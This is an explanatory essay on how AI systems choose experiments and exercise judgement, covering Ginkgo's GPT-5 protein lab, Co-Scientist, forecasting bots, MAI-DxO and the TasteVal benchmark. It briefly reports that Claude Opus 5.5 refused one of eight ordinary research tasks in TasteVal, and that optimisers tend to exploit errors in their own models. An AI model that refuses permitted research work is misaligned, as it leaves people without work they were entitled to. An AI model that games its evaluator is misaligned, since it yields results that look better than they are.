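Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best recipe so far makes 100 milligrams of a protein. The model predicts 102 for recipe A, with an uncertainty of 1, and 95 for recipe B, with an uncertainty of 15. The expected gain is 2.0 milligrams for A and 3.8 for B. The program tests B because it has a fair chance of being much better than the current best, even though it will probably turn out worse.

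A researcher who wants to know which hypothesis is true can have the program select experiments by expected information instead of expected gain. The program then tends to choose tests that split the remaining hypotheses evenly.

*ART* (2019) describes a program of this kind for synthetic biology that recommends which engineered microbes to build next. The method depends on good estimates of uncertainty. If the program underestimates the uncertainty of its predictions for some group of designs, it may never test them. It also tends to pick designs that its model overrates, much as game-playing agents exploit errors in a learned simulator, but a real experiment then exposes each error.

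### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a large study in which a language model chose the experiments. The task was to make protein cheaply without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, mix the extract with DNA that encodes the protein, and add chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The yield depends heavily on the mixture.

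In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design mixtures, and software rejected any that the lab's robots couldn't make. On each plate, robots in Boston prepared four copies each of 78 mixtures, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then read the results, wrote down its interpretation and designed the next plates. It had no data for the first round, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

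Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Elsewhere in the paper, and in OpenAI's summary, the totals are about 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

The comparison mixture came from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, which Olsen and colleagues had published the year before. The costs below are for small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates do.

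| Mixture | Cost per gram | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in plates (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest from GPT-5 | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent from GPT-5 | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest plate yield among GPT-5's six best | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

The cost fell by 40 percent. Smith and colleagues took the older mixture's figures from the earlier paper and did not make it again in their own laboratory, so differences in extract or technique could account for some of the drop. People picked promising mixtures from the plates and tested them in tubes by hand. The table shows that the plates were an imperfect guide to results in tubes, since the GPT-5 mixture that was cheapest in tubes had less than half the plate yield of the other two GPT-5 mixtures.

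Olsen's team had tested 1,231 mixtures, about a twenty-fourth as many as Smith and colleagues. They varied the ingredients in a planned pattern that let them separate each ingredient's effect statistically. Smith and colleagues report many mixtures cheaper than Olsen's in the fourth round, but they had already tested 12,744 mixtures in the first three. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can run a long search in a real laboratory, but weak evidence that it chooses experiments better than specialists do.

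### What GPT-5 chose and what people chose

People set the goal, wrote the robots' instructions and decided how much extract and DNA went into each well. The extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of Olsen's mixture. Ginkgo's protocol used 25 percent extract and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre, compared with 30 percent and 8.7 nanomoles per litre in Olsen's.

A litre of Olsen's mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of GPT-5's cheapest cost about $1,283. Using less extract and DNA accounts for about $328 of the difference, and the other chemicals, which GPT-5 chose, account for roughly $65. At Olsen's yield, using less extract and DNA would alone have cut the cost of the protein from $698 to about $562 a gram, half of the total saving. GPT-5 may have contributed to that half too, because less extract would normally produce less protein, and its mixtures produced more.

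Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and changed the DNA after the third round. At the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper. Results then improved sharply, but because so much changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

The best evidence of GPT-5's good judgement is what it suggested before it had Olsen's paper. It identified certain building blocks of RNA as a major expense and proposed cheaper substitutes, including ribose and potassium phosphate, which had been critical to Olsen's savings. It also suggested more than 20 additional chemicals, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. This is an example of transfer, since most of the relevant chemistry was already in the literature.

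GPT-5 also found in the first round that copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields. People traced this to problems with the stock solutions and fixed them, which reduced the typical variation to 17 percent. Only two of the 480 plates had a basic design error. In one, a unit-conversion mistake left only two sugars in every well.

Its explanations are less secure. In the last round, mixtures with the additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it, and GPT-5 concluded that spermidine helps. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it to ones that were better for other reasons. Smith and colleagues call such conclusions plausible but say they need more experiments. They also tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins. Only six appeared clearly in a standard test, whereas Olsen's mixture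 had worked for more than 20.

Michael Jewett, the Stanford professor whose laboratory produced Olsen's mixture, objected that robots had let OpenAI run far more experiments than his students could do by hand. He asked who would find the better recipe if both sides had robots. According to Zhang (张), in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计*, Ginkgo planned a match between Jewett and OpenAI's agents for September 2026. Shortly before the first round, Ginkgo canceled the match and opened the contest to any scientist, partly because an AI proof about fluid flow had just alarmed many researchers.

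The new contest was due to run from mid-October to the end of the year, with three proteins of increasing difficulty. Ginkgo's robots make every team's mixtures, and each team may add up to ten chemicals not on Ginkgo's list. The contest could answer Jewett's question if every team gets the same number of experiments.

### Choosing drugs with Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist has had to choose among far fewer experiments. It is a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a test by Gary Peltz of Stanford, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring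 and encouraged liver cells to regenerate.

Each side had only a few experiments, so success depended on which drugs it chose. But five drugs in total are weak evidence that one side chose better. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who picked them, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. The result would be far more convincing with 50 drugs on each side. Peltz had also chosen the disease, and success in liver cells is only an early step towards a treatment.

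In another test, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. His team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses, which let them enter new species. The team had not published this answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the correct one first.

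Ranking the right answer first could have saved the team years, because they would have known what to test. They would still have had to test it, and the other four explanations might have looked just as persuasive to someone who didn't know the answer. This is also a single case, which people remember because it succeeded. The value of Co-Scientist's rankings depends on how often its first choice is wrong.

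### Proteins designed by general models

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general language models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests across five targets, some of these proteins showed evidence of binding to their intended target. In a second experiment, the models wrote new amino acid sequences for given protein shapes.

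Specialised programs could already design proteins, so the advance is that a general model can do it. Such a model could in principle read about a disease, choose a target and design a protein to bind to it. How much laboratory work this saves depends on the share of designs that bind. A chemist can find a binder in a few tests if one design in three works, but needs a large screening programme if only one in a thousand does. In these experiments, the models designed proteins for the laboratory to test but, unlike in Ginkgo's loop, did not use the results to plan a long series of further rounds.

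### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI also produces candidate explanations from existing data. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a search through measurements from millions of brain cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* adds that nearly 2,000 agents analysed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mice. The explanations they proposed still need laboratory tests, which will take much longer than the search.

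The survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that many laboratories have this problem. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Hall reports that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions, and Google sells AI.

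In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, said it had not measured the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Participants, who worked in the US and the UK, reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. About half of the participants also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

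Blekhman makes the pessimistic case in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. This is true if the number of experiments stays the same. But if experiments take 60 percent of the time and better hypotheses halve the number needed, the project becomes 30 percent shorter, even when the AI produces them no faster than a person would. So AI that chooses experiments well could save far more time than AI that only reads and writes quickly.

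### Why robots can run so few kinds of experiment

More robots would shorten the backlog, but they suit only some experiments. Ginkgo's task was nearly ideal for automation. Every mixture was a small amount of liquid in a standard plate, which robotic arms could pass from one instrument to the next. The protein's glow gave a number that software could read immediately. The same instructions worked for thousands of mixtures, so writing them was worth the effort.

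Even there, people prepared the extract, loaded the chemicals and dealt with stock solutions that formed solids. Thick liquids needed different handling from thin ones. An experiment on mice is much harder to automate, because someone has to handle each animal, notice signs of illness and decide whether an odd result comes from the drug. A laboratory that needs such an experiment only once may find it quicker to do by hand than to program.

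Older equipment adds to the difficulty because it was designed for people to operate. Sisson reports that the researchers who built the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Engineers can solve such problems one at a time, but they can't make cells grow much faster.

### Learning from slow and doubtful results

An AI system also has to learn from the few results it gets. Zitnik and her co-authors describe feedback in biomedical research as sparse, delayed and noisy, and note that most evidence for AI completing the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is still anecdotal.

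Few laboratory projects produce enough results for reinforcement learning. Smith and colleagues say their project produced enough, but they had almost 150,000 measurements of one narrow problem. In most projects, the system would have to rely on in-context learning.

Delay makes it harder to learn which decision caused a failure. If a mouse experiment fails after four months, the cause could be the hypothesis, the dose or a batch of cells that someone chose at the start. Meanwhile the system has to plan other experiments without knowing the answer.

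Noise means that a single failure should seldom settle a question. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30 percent chance of being true. The experiment comes out positive 80 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. After a negative result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9 percent

A positive result would have raised the probability to 77 percent. If a researcher dropped every such hypothesis after one failure, about one in eleven of those dropped would be true. Whether to repeat the experiment depends on its cost and on what else the laboratory could test.

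Zitnik and her co-authors propose that AI should keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, and review all the hypotheses as results accumulate. Scientists would still choose which experiments to pursue. An AI system could be very good at this bookkeeping, because it can reread hundreds of old results whenever a new one arrives, while people tend to forget failed experiments.

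### Working without a procedure

In the Ginkgo experiment, people had worked out the laboratory procedure before GPT-5 began. A benchmark from August 2026 suggests how much such help matters. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-BENCH*, turned 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields into tasks for AI agents. The agents worked on a computer with data that the researchers supplied, and they ran no laboratory experiments. Each task came in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring:

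| Guidance | Average score of 18 systems | Score of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Method and detailed procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Neither | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Neither, with irrelevant information added | 27.0 | 50.4 |

The average fell by almost 22 points when the agents had to work without the detailed procedure, but by only another 2.5 when they also had to choose the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly struggle to turn a method into a complete series of steps. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because an agent that follows the original procedure is more likely to match the reference results than one that makes different but reasonable choices.

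The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, did about as well when it chose its own method as when it was given one. A lower setting scored 40.9 on the version without guidance, so more reasoning closed part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, reports that the company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, interprets raw laboratory data better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still falls short on some of the 100 routine tasks.

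Agents will probably need human procedures for longer in laboratory research than in research they can do entirely on a computer, because trial and error is far more expensive in a laboratory.

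## Forecasting, diagnosis and study results: judgement where feedback is slow

A chemist can repeat an experiment, even an expensive one. A forecaster learns the result of an election only once, often months after predicting it, and a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. No simulator of politics or illness is accurate enough to practise in, so an AI system has to rely mainly on transfer, which means applying what it learned from other training data.

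### How to score a forecast

A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

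The forecasting website Metaculus uses logarithms instead. Suppose two people forecast a yes-or-no question and gave probabilities of p₁ and p₂ to what happened. The first person's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p₁/p₂). Someone who said 70 percent gets 15 points against someone who said 60. This formula penalises overconfidence heavily, and someone who said 1 percent loses 230 points to someone who said 10.

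### How forecasting bots work

A forecasting bot is a program that runs a language model through a series of steps. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest against 172 other bots. Its maker says it starts by searching several news and web services at once. It also takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question and has a model read them.

The model then estimates a probability. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. It also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly.

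Finally, many bots repeat the process and combine the estimates. This helps only as far as the estimates have different errors. If each has an error variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has a variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

At ρ = 0.6, averaging ten estimates reduces the variance to 0.64σ², and averaging even a thousand can't reduce it below 0.6σ². The 11th-place bot included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate weakly with those of the other models the bot used.

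Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on questions whose answers are already known, giving it only news from before the outcome. The model can attempt the same question a thousand times, but the outcome is still a single observation. If an event had a 30 percent chance and happened, too much training on that question would teach the model to treat the event as certain. The method therefore needs many different questions.

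It also risks leakage, in which the model already has access to the answer. If an election took place in March and the model's training text runs to June, that text may include the result. A search can also reveal the answer if it finds an article updated after the event. Suppose a model has a true Brier score of 0.15 but leakage lets it answer a fifth of the questions perfectly. Its measured score will be 0.12, which looks like a real improvement. Leakage during training does more harm, because it rewards the model for recalling answers and so does less to improve its forecasting.

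Lightning Rod (2026), a company that makes small forecasting models, points out that answers to questions about the future can't be memorised or looked up. Live tournaments are therefore the best evidence, though forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

### Results against the best forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the summer Cup. This was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

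When a forecasting tournament has many entrants and few questions, the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent tournaments to exhibition games, even though he works with Preseen and would benefit from a stronger conclusion.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and picks the bot team by its results on other questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals:

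| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70 percent chance, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8 percent.

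Slow feedback makes forecasters hard to evaluate as well as to train. The summer result is a statistical tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so one team could be moderately better. The spring margin was 3.6 points on 99 questions. Confirming a lead as small as 1.25 points would take about 830 questions, or nearly three years of tournaments, and the models would have changed long before then.

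Individual professionals still tended to do better than individual bots in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in July that the two were probably level (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the AI systems rely on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. An AI that copies the market will overreact to the news whenever the market does. The criticism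 is fair for questions that come with a market price, and copying that price would have beaten most of the entrants on ForecastBench. It doesn't explain the Metaculus results as easily, because the professionals could look up market prices too.

Broad knowledge does transfer to forecasting. Bots now do about as well as people who have specialised in it for years, even though nobody could train them on thousands of repeats of the same Nepali election. Much of their success seems to come from thorough research. De Neufville thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but he says it can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

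### Questions about what would happen if

Scientists usually need answers to conditional questions, such as what a drug will do if the dose doubles, rather than forecasts of who will win an election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the top superforecasters.

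Causal questions are even harder. If voters tend to change governments during recessions, a new government will often inherit a weak economy it didn't cause, and nobody can rerun the election with a different winner to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can check a causal forecast by reloading a saved position, changing one thing and seeing what follows. But skill at Freeciv may not carry over to real economies.

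Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved two of them by November. A single miss like this proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are more serious. Forecasters who give extra weight to the status quo do better on most questions but worse when the world changes quickly.

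### Diagnosis

Doctors also judge cases with little feedback, and they can choose what to find out next. Microsoft tested this skill in a study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
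| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases. The differences are large, and MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets, while the physicians found the journal's cases harder. One would expect this pattern if breadth of knowledge made the difference, because a generalist may never have seen a certain rare disease, whereas a model may have read hundreds of reports about it. A specialist in that disease would be harder to outperform.

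If a journal published a case before the model's training cutoff, the solution may be in its training data, so cases published after the cutoff give a cleaner test.

Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or get worse while they wait for a test. A doctor can also see that a real patient is struggling to breathe without having to ask. The physicians' score of 47 percent on typical emergency cases seems low for practising doctors, which suggests that the simulation removed some of what they normally rely on. It also left out the harm that an unnecessary biopsy can do to a patient.

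A collection of puzzling cases also overrepresents rare diseases. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of people with a rare disease and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of everyone else. If one in ten patients in the collection has the disease, a patient who tests positive has a 91 percent chance of having it. In a clinic where one patient in 10,000 has it, that chance is less than 1 percent. A system that does well on the collection could therefore alarm and overtest ordinary patients. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow real patients, perhaps for months, which brings back the slow feedback that the simulation avoided.

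### Predicting the results of studies

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) tested the same kind of judgement in social science, comparing 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Participants were told which features had been measured in a collection of academic papers, such as the estimated share of female authors. Before seeing the results, they had to say which features would best predict whether a paper discussed racial or gender inequality. They then did the same for pairs of features whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

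A machine learning analysis of the papers supplied the correct answers. Since these patterns were new, the models couldn't have memorised them, though they had probably read many of the papers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing would score 0. "Combined" is the score of the whole group's pooled prediction.

| Task | Average model | Average researcher | Models combined | Researchers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
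| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

On pairs of features for gender, both groups were close to guessing. People who had published on inequality did slightly better, at 0.118.

On single features, pooling helped the researchers more than the models because the researchers' predictions varied more. Across all the tasks, their predictions were 86 percent more diverse than the models', so more of their errors cancelled out, as the variance formula for bots implies. A laboratory that replaced a varied group of scientists with 25 similar models could lose some of this benefit.

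Participants also explained their predictions and revised the explanations after seeing the results. Independent raters preferred the models' theories, which were longer and had more causal steps, but the extra complexity didn't make predictions more accurate. The models revised their theories more heavily than people did, but only people made larger changes where their predictions had been further off. This suggests that the models' broad knowledge gave them good first guesses without making them equally good at learning from mistakes. That matters in a data-scarce field, where a researcher has to learn as much as possible from each surprise.

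### Why prediction helps least with surprises

Good predictions save experiments because a laboratory can skip those whose results it can predict confidently. If a well-calibrated model is 95 percent sure of a yes-or-no result, the experiment yields only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both outcomes are equally likely. In a search for drugs, suppose 10 of 100 candidates work, and a model picks out 20 that include 8 of them. Testing only those 20 takes 2.5 tests per success instead of 10, but misses two drugs that work.

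The results a model fails to predict may be the most interesting. A model learns what to expect largely from published work, so it will usually give a low probability to a result that contradicts accepted ideas, and it will usually be right. But if such results turn up in 2 percent of experiments, a program that always predicts the accepted answer will be correct 98 percent of the time and still miss all of them.

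Suppose overturning a theory would be worth 200 times the cost of the experiment. The experiment is then worth four times its cost if it has a 2 percent chance of success, but less than half its cost if the chance is 0.2 percent. Someone would have to run hundreds of such experiments, nearly all of which would fail, to learn which of these chances a model's "very unlikely" corresponds to in practice. Few fields can afford that, so a model's judgement is hardest to check where a mistake would do science the most harm.

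Li and colleagues found signs of this problem in both people and models. Only 18 of the 98 participants picked the share of female authors as a predictor of papers on racial inequality, though it was among the strongest. Most apparently expected only features related to race to predict papers on race, and likewise for gender. Many also chose a pair of features that had the opposite effect from the one they expected. Asking a model for a second opinion is of little use when it has learned the same assumption.

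### Better than the average expert or better than all of them

The forecasting bots have matched experts, and MAI-DxO has beaten generalist physicians on average in simulated cases. Neither result shows that an AI can detect something no expert could.

The physicians' 36 percent is an average, and different doctors may have solved different cases. If ten doctors each had a 36 percent chance and made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right 99 percent of the time. Real doctors often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a system can still beat the average doctor by a wide margin without solving any case that all of them got wrong. A better test would count how many cases the AI got right among those that every specialist got wrong. In forecasting, researchers could test whether combining the bots' predictions with the professionals' beats the professionals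 alone. If it does, the bots' predictions contain information that the professionals' predictions lack.

The race task with pairs of features comes closest. The average model scored 0.400 on it, higher than the 0.348 scored by the pooled prediction of all 73 researchers, though some individual researchers may have scored higher than the average model. On the corresponding gender task, the models did no better than chance.

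## AI research: experiments that cost computing time

An AI researcher can test whether a change to a training method helps by training one network with it and one without, then comparing their scores. Because all of this happens on computers, a program can reset and rerun the experiment, whereas a political forecaster may wait months to learn a single outcome. Observations are scarce only because computing costs money, and the cost depends on the size of the experiment.

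Suppose an H100, a common AI chip, costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. By the 6ND rule, training a network of 1 billion parameters with ten passes through 100 million words takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One chip could do this in five and a half hours, for $14. A training run using 20,000 chips for three months would cost about $108 million. A company can afford to run the small experiment many thousands of times, but even a rich company can seldom repeat the large one. AI research on small networks is therefore almost as convenient as research on Go, but at full size it has some of the problems of a clinical trial.

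### A test of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose such experiments and interpret the results. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training text, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but the paper includes an example that was not used in the test. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million that will train the best small model. Every language counts equally, although the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

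The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result, so the model gains nothing from being a good programmer. The model can then plan another experiment, and may continue until it has used 40 hours of the chip's time, worth $100. It receives scores on one set of data as it works, but its final result is determined by a hidden set.

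Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. After 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field, at least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

The main measure is a ratio called the compute multiplier:

multiplier = (computing the expert needed to reach score s) / (computing the model needed to reach s)

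Here s is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn first compare models far from the human level with other models, then convert the result. They combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and ¼ on another average to 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) | Experiments per run |
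|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 85 |

A model that matched the expert's 40-hour result in 17 hours would get a multiplier of about 2.3. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, while an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and results vary enormously between them.

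This is close to the comparison that matters for data-scarce fields, since the model and the specialists had the same limit on observations. Opus 5.5 did better after about two dozen experiments, far too few for ordinary training, so it must have relied on what it had learned from the machine learning literature and on in-context learning. The two or three experts per task were not the best in the world, but the comparison is still demanding because it sets a model's typical run against the best human attempt.

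### What the models did well and badly

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because results improve slowly with extra computing. If ten times as much computing raises a score by 44 percent, 2.3 times as much raises it by 14 percent, which matches the two figures for Opus 5.5. A modest improvement in the result can therefore correspond to a large saving in experiments.

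Extra thinking may replace some experiments too. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, reason between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, often predicted the numerical result in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38 percent, though with so few tasks that could be chance. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the minimum error that random variation allows.

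The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was just noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the experts with the strongest runs began by repeating one to see how much its score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

The models also needed a clear target. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and gave no scores along the way, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, but one would expect a drop from a learner that has practised mainly on tasks where its answers are checked.

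### From one chip to a full training run

The training run on 20,000 chips uses about a million times TasteVal's budget. Researchers can't compare many methods at that size, so they test small networks and extrapolate, which can lead them to choose the wrong method. Suppose method A leaves an avoidable loss of C^−0.05 and method B leaves 1.1 × C^−0.06, where C is computing as a multiple of that used in the smallest experiment. B's avoidable loss is 10 percent higher than A's at C = 1 and 5 percent higher at C = 100. The two are equal at about C = 14,000, and at C = 1,000,000 B's is 4 percent lower.

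A researcher who runs only the smallest experiment will choose the wrong method. One who runs both sizes within budget will see the gap shrink and may guess that the curves cross, provided that chance variation is much smaller than 5 percent. Repeating experiments is important here, and Fable 5.1 seldom did so. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that models choose small experiments well, but it doesn't show how well they would decide how to spend $108 million.

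It also gives them the problem. Deciding which problem is worth solving is part of research taste, and the models have no score to guide that choice. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better research taste alone could make AI progress feed on itself rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that choosing problems improves as fast as choosing experiments and that the trend holds at full scale.

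### Whether AI research is already faster

Companies' own progress is more direct evidence about large-scale research, though it is harder to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

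*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that larger training runs don't explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

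The 80 percent is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments as well. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. If both grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by this share gives 44 percent for AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

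Under the same formula, the computing that experiments need limits how much extra labour can speed up research. With computing fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would take 66 times as much labour. Choosing better experiments, by contrast, has the same effect as adding computing. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to all of a company's experiments, progress would be 45 percent faster.

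The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with speeding up his company's work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published in late November, he called the use of AI to build better AI a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His interview is weaker evidence than METR's measurements, especially since he has products to promote.

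OpenAI's figures measure activity more than progress. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every human working day, and running a record number of experiments per researcher. He cautions that extra computing may explain part of the record and that more experiments don't necessarily mean more scientific progress.

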